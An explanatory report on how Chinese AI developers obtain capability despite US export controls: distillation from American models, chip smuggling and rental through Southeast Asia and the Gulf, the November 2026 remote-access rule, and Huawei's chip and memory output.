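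A student model can do better than its teacher on some tasks, because developers don't have to copy the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 60% of the time. If a developer collects four independent attempts at every problem and keeps the correct ones, it will have a right answer to about 97% of the problems. A student trained on those answers could be more reliable than the teacher. In practice the gain is smaller, because a teacher that fails a hard problem once will often fail it four times. The developer also needs some way to check the answers. It can also combine the best answers from several teachers, or use a teacher to grade its own model's answers during training.

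*Hiding in Plain Sight* says that distilled models match and sometimes surpass their teachers. Its evidence appears to be DeepSeek's R1 paper, in which the distilled models beat several other companies' models but all scored below R1 on the main maths, science and coding tests. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The Shanghai researchers similarly worried that too much distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

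Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a harder case for Bessent. In Anthropic's tests, it came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks on Chrome. Zhipu can't have learned this from Mythos Preview's answers in the usual way, because Anthropic never opened that model to the public and says it has seen no attempt to distil it. Anthropic says Zhipu instead learned from the best model of another American company, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. That other model may have been about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, in which case Zhipu was still following. But reinforcement learning, which suits hacking tasks, could also have taken GLM-5.3 some way beyond what it learned from the other model's answers.

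## How do third countries supply chips and computing power to barred developers?

Training on another model's answers takes few advanced chips, but the reinforcement learning that often follows takes many. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers, who can get these chips through other countries in three ways. Smugglers buy servers in the name of a permitted customer and send them on to China. Front companies order chips from foreign factories for a firm that couldn't order them itself. Data centres outside China rent their chips to Chinese developers.

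Smuggling had probably supplied about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025, though estimates differ widely. Companies rented openly, and apparently legally, until the United States began to require licences for large rentals in November 2026. (Some sales to China are allowed: Nvidia has sold it the weaker H20, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to licensed sales of the H200.)

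### How a smuggled server travels

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting an American company's servers to China. Fortune (2026) identified the company as Super Micro and the chips in the servers as Nvidia's H200 and B200. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

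1. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers in its own name. False documents showed that company as the final user.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The defendants put thousands of dummy servers in the buyer's warehouse to fool Super Micro's auditors and, later, inspectors from the US Commerce Department. Cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

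The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of them were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not given a total for any other period, though news reports sometimes treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. The rush may have been related to the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to require licences for Southeast Asia from 15 May.

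The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. As a rough estimate, $510 million would buy about 17,000 chips at that price, and $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes the account of the scheme more credible, but doesn't establish who received the servers. AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* says Bloomberg named the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba said it had no business ties with OBON or Super Micro and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Prosecutors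 haven't charged Super Micro, which put Liaw and Chang on leave, stopped working with Sun and said the alleged conduct broke its policies (eWeek, *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*).

Other alleged schemes depended on a false destination. Taiwanese prosecutors accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The paperwork listed Japan as the destination, but 74 of the servers reached China. Investigators found the scheme while looking into drug smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. In another American case, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an attempt to send chips worth millions of dollars to China through Thailand.

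### What investigators know about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming firm into one of Asia's biggest buyers of American chips, according to The Indian Express. It reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026 (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*). US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China.

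Three countries have investigated Megaspeed, and each could see only part of the chips' route. The United States opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. If the reported purchase dates are right, Megaspeed kept getting chips for another eight months, presumably from other sellers.

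Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 and didn't learn of the American one until a joint inspection that June. Its police are investigating whether servers that companies declared as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere. They found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed any offence over those declarations, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). They gave her a stern warning for understating her role at the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people is still open. Singapore also says that Super Micro gave it only limited cooperation and that Washington provided little help despite repeated requests.

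Malaysian police have been investigating suspected diversion of AI chips through the country since April 2025. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left Malaysia (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). But Malaysia's trade ministry said it was still checking and had never cleared Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, of wrongdoing (The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026)). Malaysia has required a permit to re-export such chips only since July 2025, so it may have few records of earlier shipments.

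Megaspeed denies illicit trading and says that American and Malaysian officials and Nvidia inspected it and found nothing wrong. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips. On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American goods (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Officials will presume that any licence application should be refused, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a risk, so the listing doesn't prove smuggling. By late November no government had announced charges against Megaspeed.

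The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reported that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Its customers could have used every chip remotely from China even if none had left Malaysia, so an accurate count of the chips would address only half of the American complaint.

### How many chips got through?

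Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China start from a small number of exposed cases. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, combined such evidence in a probabilistic model and concluded that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025)). The evidence included 132 listings found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called these data "patchy and likely unreliable" (CNAS, 2025).

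Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period, up to the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative journalism pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent counts a chip by its arithmetic speed relative to an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so it ignores differences in memory and networking.

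The 660,000 would make up about 35% of China's compute. Epoch AI says the documented 300,000 equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Adding the 660,000 smuggled chips brings the total to nearly 1.9 million.

SemiAnalysis arrived at a much larger total by tracking where chips go after production. In November 2026 it estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, not counting chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. It didn't explain how it had converted chips into power. Tom's Hardware assumed that the figure covered only the chips' own rated power, but servers also need electricity for processors, networking and fans. Nvidia rates its eight-chip servers at about 10.2 kilowatts with H200s and 14.3 kilowatts with B200s. The assumption makes a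 large difference:

| If the 1.5 gigawatts were all | Counting the chips' power alone | Counting whole servers |
|---|---|---|
| H200s | 2.1 million chips (2.1 million H100-equivalents) | 1.2 million chips (1.2 million) |
| B200s | 1.5 million chips (3.4 million H100-equivalents) | 840,000 chips (1.9 million) |

Only the lowest of these results falls within Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so another ten months or so of smuggling could explain part of the difference. SemiAnalysis says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion, but the department hasn't published one. Epoch AI's range is easier to defend because outsiders can check the cases behind it. It could still be too low, since the Taiwanese case came to light only by accident.

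Gaps in customs records may also point to chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Selling servers with restricted chips to China breaks American law, so Malaysian exporters may have had more reason than Chinese importers to hide the trade. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 107,000 chips at $30,000 each. However, customs services often classify the same goods differently, which may explain part of the gap.

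### How Huawei got chips made in Taiwan

Huawei can't legally use TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make its AI chips, because TSMC's factories depend on American technology. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The design matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American authorities. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

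American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, and the center estimated that about 75% of these chips survived packaging, so two million dies would yield about 750,000 finished chips. Each has around 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed, making the total equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. With Heim's estimate, the total would be nearly 900,000.

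That makes this one screening failure about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. Huawei got less from it in practice because Ascend chips are harder to program than Nvidia's, and each needs high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had to buy or stockpile.

TSMC knew what it was making but not who would use it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It requires a chip factory to treat an advanced processor as a restricted data-centre chip unless an approved designer ordered it or the factory can show that the chip is too small to be restricted. In November 2026 BIS removed two of the ways to show this for designers in China, dozens of other countries that already needed licences, and five newly controlled countries. Under these rules, an order like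 Sophgo's would need a licence, whatever the customer said about its purpose.

The restrictions also affect companies with no link to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Renting chips outside China

A company that rents computing power abroad doesn't need to import chips. Its engineers send data to a foreign data centre, train the model there and bring back the weights. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data, where their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers.

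Large companies also rent computing power. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Malaysia was then adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel said much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

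The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, about 2,300 in all, after lining up INF Tech of Shanghai as the customer. An American firm part-owned by Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker, sold the racks. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement was legal if INF Tech didn't use the chips for military or intelligence work.

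The White House accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining its Nvidia chips in Thailand as well as using them remotely. The administration hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check this. The two parts of the claim are legally different. If smugglers had brought the chips into Thailand, everyone who knowingly handled them could be liable. If a Thai company had bought them properly and rented them out, the case would have depended on how officials interpreted a disputed phrase in the 2023 rule.

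Access to rented chips is also easier to cut off than access to smuggled ones. Oracle cancelled a lease to Tencent, and Zhipu delayed releases when it lost access to rented processors. SemiAnalysis therefore favours letting Chinese developers rent limited amounts from trusted companies, since American authorities could monitor their use and end it. This control also gives Chinese developers a reason to want chips in China, even smuggled or inferior ones.

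### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed an American licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. It applies to a firm with a Chinese parent company even if the firm is based elsewhere.

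The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips that those companies can use. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 494.75 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Each step counts as two operations, so the calculation is:

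494.75 × 2 × 16 = 15,832

A data centre can let Chinese companies use up to 757 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, without exceeding the limit of 12 million TPP. National Law Review (2026) puts the equivalent for newer hardware at 334 B200s, or five racks of 72 B200s each. The 32 racks in Indonesia total 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit.

A lab could still train a large model within the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. On 757 H100s, that would take about five months. A lab also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, so 757 wouldn't be enough to compete at the frontier.

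Before shipping to a data centre, a seller must now get the data centre's own checks on who its clients are and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide these, officials will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The duty also covers cases where a permitted client trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

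Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that an operator that later changes what its chips are used for may also need a licence, even if it had no part in importing them.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the user is, because officials think diversion is more likely there. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month. Holland & Knight describes another requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies. Commerce could also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

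### Why the earlier rules didn't stop this

After the first controls of October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security saw Chinese companies getting restricted goods through other countries. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore required licences for many more destinations, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia (Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). The total came to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia weren't among them.

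The 2023 rule also banned unlicensed sales anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent company in China. Most companies took this to cover buying chips, not renting time on them, and BIS had long advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules. BIS now says that the phrase has always covered cases in which a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that thought otherwise should report themselves.

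The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled chips much more broadly. It would have let the United States and 18 allies buy freely, barred sales to China and other embargoed countries, and limited purchases by everyone else. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025), BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions. According to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it kept licence requirements for most Gulf states but lifted them for Malaysia.

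| | October 2023 rule | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that need licences | 43 | Most of the world | The existing list and five more |
| Remote use by Chinese firms | Unclear until BIS's 2026 reading | Limited indirectly, by restricting chips and weights | Licence above 12 million TPP |
| Amount allowed without a licence | No general allowance | 26.9 million TPP per customer a year (about 1,700 H100s) | Up to 12 million TPP of access for Chinese firms |
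| Model weights | Not covered | Most powerful closed models | Not covered |
| Applied | Since November 2023 | Never | Since 19 November 2026 |

BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule and the 2026 limit catch different arrangements. Suppose one Chinese company rents H100s outside China:

| Arrangement | More than half of the data centre? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of a centre's 1,000 chips | Yes | No |
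| 4,000 of a centre's 10,000 chips | No | Yes |
| 700 of 2,000 chips at each of two separate centres | No | No |
| 700 of 2,000 chips at each of two linked centres | No | Yes |

The third arrangement needs no licence under either test, and a company could in principle repeat it at many sites. Training one model across these sites would be difficult, because the chips must normally exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would make them "linked data centers". Separate sites would still be useful for answering customers' questions or running many small experiments.

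The exception for recommendation systems could be important for ByteDance and other companies with large social media or shopping businesses. They can rent any amount of computing power if they use it only to rank or suggest content or products and the supplier notifies BIS. The same chips can also train a language model, so the supplier would have to trust its customer or find a way to monitor the work.

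The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. A chip installed in Texas hasn't been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the text of the rule doesn't prevent a Chinese company from renting it. This is strange for a rule meant to limit China's access to American chips, although American officials can also monitor data centres more easily in the United States than abroad.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of it without the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would give it authority over remote use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. The rule also requires operators to get a licence if they provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, but doesn't define "significant" or identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

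Enforcement may be even harder, because BIS would have to check data centres in many countries. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, said on ChinaTalk in 2025 that BIS's capacity to do so was quite limited. The Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared dummy servers for a Commerce inspection, and a false customer list would be cheaper to produce and harder to detect.

### What Malaysia and Singapore want

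Malaysia wants both American chips and Chinese tenants for its data centres, and until recently it could have both. Data centres bring construction, land sales and demand for electricity. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL built one with Nvidia next to one run by the Chinese operator GDS. The US government has pressed Malaysia to stop chips from leaving the country, and the Malaysian government has largely complied. It introduced its re-export permit in July 2025 and signed a trade agreement that October in which it promised to align with American export controls. In November 2026, it said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

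Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia even if the chips never leave the country. A data centre called A201, due to open there in 2027, is expected to provide a Chinese technology company with computing power from hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, according to a New York Times report cited by Outlook India. Whether Malaysia also refuses such customers will show whose side it takes more clearly than whether it keeps the chips in the country.

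Malaysia has also looked into buying Chinese hardware. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. BIS had warned earlier that month that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American rules. Malaysia's own AI development is at an early stage. YTL released a Malay-language model, ILMU, in 2025, but it doesn't compete with the leading American or Chinese systems.

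Singapore earns more from trade than from hosting. Companies place orders and issue invoices there for goods that are shipped elsewhere. Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 financial year, but Nvidia said that less than 2% of sales involved shipments to Singapore. Ordering and invoicing through Singapore is ordinary business practice, but it is also convenient for buyers who want to hide where their goods are going.

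The government says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Its prosecutors rely on fraud law instead. In the cases so far, they allege that defendants lied to a server supplier about who would use the goods, or dealt in servers linked to such a crime. They have charged five people and six companies, and the latest charges concern 917 servers that two firms bought between May 2024 and February 2025. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

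This approach lets Singapore protect its reputation without appearing to work for Washington. The law and home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, stressed in 2025 that an anonymous tip, not an American request, had prompted the investigation (CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*). He also admitted that Singapore cannot see what happens beyond its borders, which is the approach's main weakness. After Megaspeed was blacklisted, the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, repeated that Singapore was looking only for breaches of its own laws (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026).

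Singapore's national model programme, SEA-LION, develops models for Southeast Asian languages. It based earlier versions on American open models, then in 2025 released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. A country that helps enforce American hardware controls can still choose Chinese weights if they suit its languages better.

### What the Gulf states want

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy, and they want an industry to replace oil. They have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so they have had to bargain directly with the US government. American officials worried more about large state-backed companies with Chinese partners there than about small smugglers.

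The UAE's leading AI company, G42, gave up its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to America's and to prevent diversion. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those it gets at home. In return, the United States backed a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as one of the users.

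That same month, Saudi Arabia set up its own state-backed company, Humain, whose chief executive said it wouldn't buy from Huawei. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let Humain and G42 each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one processor, 35,000 of them have about as much computing power as 119,000 H100s. The two permits together would then allow more than a third as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China.

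The bargain gives Washington influence over both companies, because each needs further licences to grow. It also gives the Gulf states influence over Washington. Once American companies depend on Gulf electricity and capital, the United States has more to lose by withholding chips from those states.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are also developing their own models, the UAE more seriously. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models, in 2023 after training it on chips rented from Amazon. In 2025 another Emirati team launched K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Saudi Arabia's main effort is ALLaM, an Arabic model that Humain offers through a chatbot. None of these has matched the best American or Chinese models. The planned campuses would give both countries far more computing power than such models need, so for now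 they are likely to earn more by renting capacity to American developers than by competing with them.

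## Do export controls slow a rival or build up its own industry?

American export controls are probably both slowing China's AI developers and building up its chip industry, at different speeds. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, and by late 2026 two of the best faced long delays to their next flagship models. The controls have also helped bring Huawei and other Chinese chip makers more orders than they can easily fill. Developers have begun to train large models on Chinese chips, but China has nowhere near enough of them to replace the chips it can't buy. Scarcity clearly influenced how Chinese engineers design models, but it's less clear that it made them more efficient than their American rivals, who were also cutting costs quickly.

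### Three claims about controls

Supporters of the controls argue that less compute means slower progress. Some critics think scarcity forces engineers to get more out of each chip. Others warn that denying chips to China creates a protected market for Huawei, which wins customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia and uses the money and experience to improve its chips.

| Claim | What it predicts | When the effect should appear |
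|---|---|---|
| Delay | Releases slip, most of all at labs that lose the most compute | Within months to two years |
| Efficiency | Chinese labs' costs fall faster than American labs' costs | Within one to two years |
| Protected market | Chinese chip makers sell more, then improve until labs can train leading models on their chips | After five years or more |

A lab that can't get new chips can keep using the ones it has, so the shortage mainly affects its next large training run. Engineers can redesign a model in one or two development cycles, but chip and memory factories take years to build and even longer to get running well. Export controls could therefore delay Chinese models in 2027 and leave Chinese labs with a stronger supplier in the 2030s. All of these timings are approximate.

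The gap between the two countries' models averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, with controls in force throughout, but this doesn't settle the argument because nobody knows how small the gap would have been without controls. Efficiency gains could have hidden a delay caused by the controls. Smuggling also weakened the controls, so the record mostly shows the effects of loosely enforced ones.

### Are Chinese models late?

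Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The model has about three trillion weights. One person familiar with the work blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

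Those limits took effect only on 19 November, so they can't explain why the model was already behind schedule. Zhipu may have been losing rented processors before then, as Tom's Hardware reported. The company also kept releasing models. On 23 November it launched GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which Zhipu says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers providers outside China. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. It expects that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the interval between major releases from six months to a year or more, in which case Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. If releases were a year apart and each Kimi model still matched the best American model from four months earlier, Moonshot's lag, averaged over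 time, would rise from seven months to ten.

That is a forecast by unnamed people about a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies can apply for licences, and Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe. But The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China".

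The effects of the chip shortage are hard to separate from those of the crackdown on distillation, because both tightened in the same few months. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, quotes Kyle Chan's view that the crackdown will have an effect sooner because it affects post-training, while limits on remote access will mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the delay to GLM-5.5 so far is better evidence of the crackdown's effect than of the chip shortage's, and the effect of the remote access limits will become visible only in 2027.

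### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

The usual evidence is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. Its technical report multiplied the chip-hours it had used by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers one successful training run, priced as if the chips were rented by the hour. It excludes research, salaries and the cost of buying chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

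V3's design is better evidence that the controls mattered. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 rules. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but H800s in the same server exchange data at less than half the speed. DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of effort into working around this. They limited how many machines each token's data could be sent to, had chips calculate and communicate at the same time, and reserved part of every chip for moving data. Other features of V3, such as using only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, save money on any hardware and would have been useful without the controls.

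Meituan had a similar problem with its LongCat-2.0 model, which it trained on Chinese chips with less memory than an H800. According to i-SCOOP, the company split the model across chips in an additional way so that it would fit.

Comparisons with American developers give mixed results. Meta used 30.8 million H100-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before V3. That is 11 times what DeepSeek used, for a model that was no better overall. But Meta had deliberately chosen a simple design that uses every weight for every token, so it may not represent what American labs could do. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, which would put V3 roughly on trend. He campaigns for export controls and gave no exact figure, but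 earlier research by Epoch AI also found rapid progress. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months in models released between 2012 and 2023, mostly before the controls existed.

*China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argued that Zhipu's success showed American sanctions weren't working. It pointed out that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 needed only eight Nvidia H20 chips, but that is the hardware needed to run the model. Training it took far more.

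The chip shortage probably affected which efficiency gains Chinese engineers looked for more than how quickly they found them. American labs can also use the methods DeepSeek publishes, and they have many more chips to run them on.

### How much computing power can Huawei produce?

A country can make up for weak chips by producing more of them, up to a point. Chris McGuire, a former US official, therefore recommended in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that people compare total computing power, which is the number of chips multiplied by their performance. Epoch AI has estimated both for 2026:

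| | Chips produced | Average performance (H100 = 1) | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about 15% of the performance, so their total computing power is less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. The ratio of Chinese to American computing power is different, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China also has imported, smuggled and rented chips. Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. For 2025, Epoch AI put it at 800,000 chips and the US Commerce Department put it at 200,000. Part of the difference may come from whether they counted chips built from foreign parts.

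Huawei's new Ascend 950 has about half an H100's performance, whereas the older 910C has about 80%. The 910C contained large dies, many of them made by TSMC. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and uses smaller dies, probably because large ones too often come out defective. Losing TSMC seems to have set Huawei back by at least one generation of chips.

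Export controls prevent SMIC from obtaining the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's latest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

SMIC has less trouble with quantity. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. But it also makes phone chips and supplies Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon hopes to produce 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

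Memory is the tighter limit. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another so that they can feed data to the processor quickly. China's memory makers have only begun to produce it. Before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks from abroad, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production that year shows how much depends on the source of the memory:

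| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of Huawei's chips use foreign memory, and those chips provide over 40% of the total computing power of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI warns that its smuggling figures are speculative.

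Without foreign memory or the slower substitute, Huawei would be much further behind. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China could supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much computing power overall. Epoch AI expects that lead to fall to about 100 times by 2028. It expects China's memory makers to narrow the HBM gap to 11 times, but Huawei's chips to fall further behind, with Nvidia getting nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

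These figures probably understate how useful Ascends are for running finished models, which depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. The 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, but it hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well these systems work.

### Can a lab train a large model on Chinese chips?

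At least one has. Meituan released LongCat-2.0 in mid-2026 with 1.6 trillion weights, about 48 billion of which are active for each token. According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the company carried out the full training run, on more than 35 trillion tokens, on specialised AI chips, and never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token:

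6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

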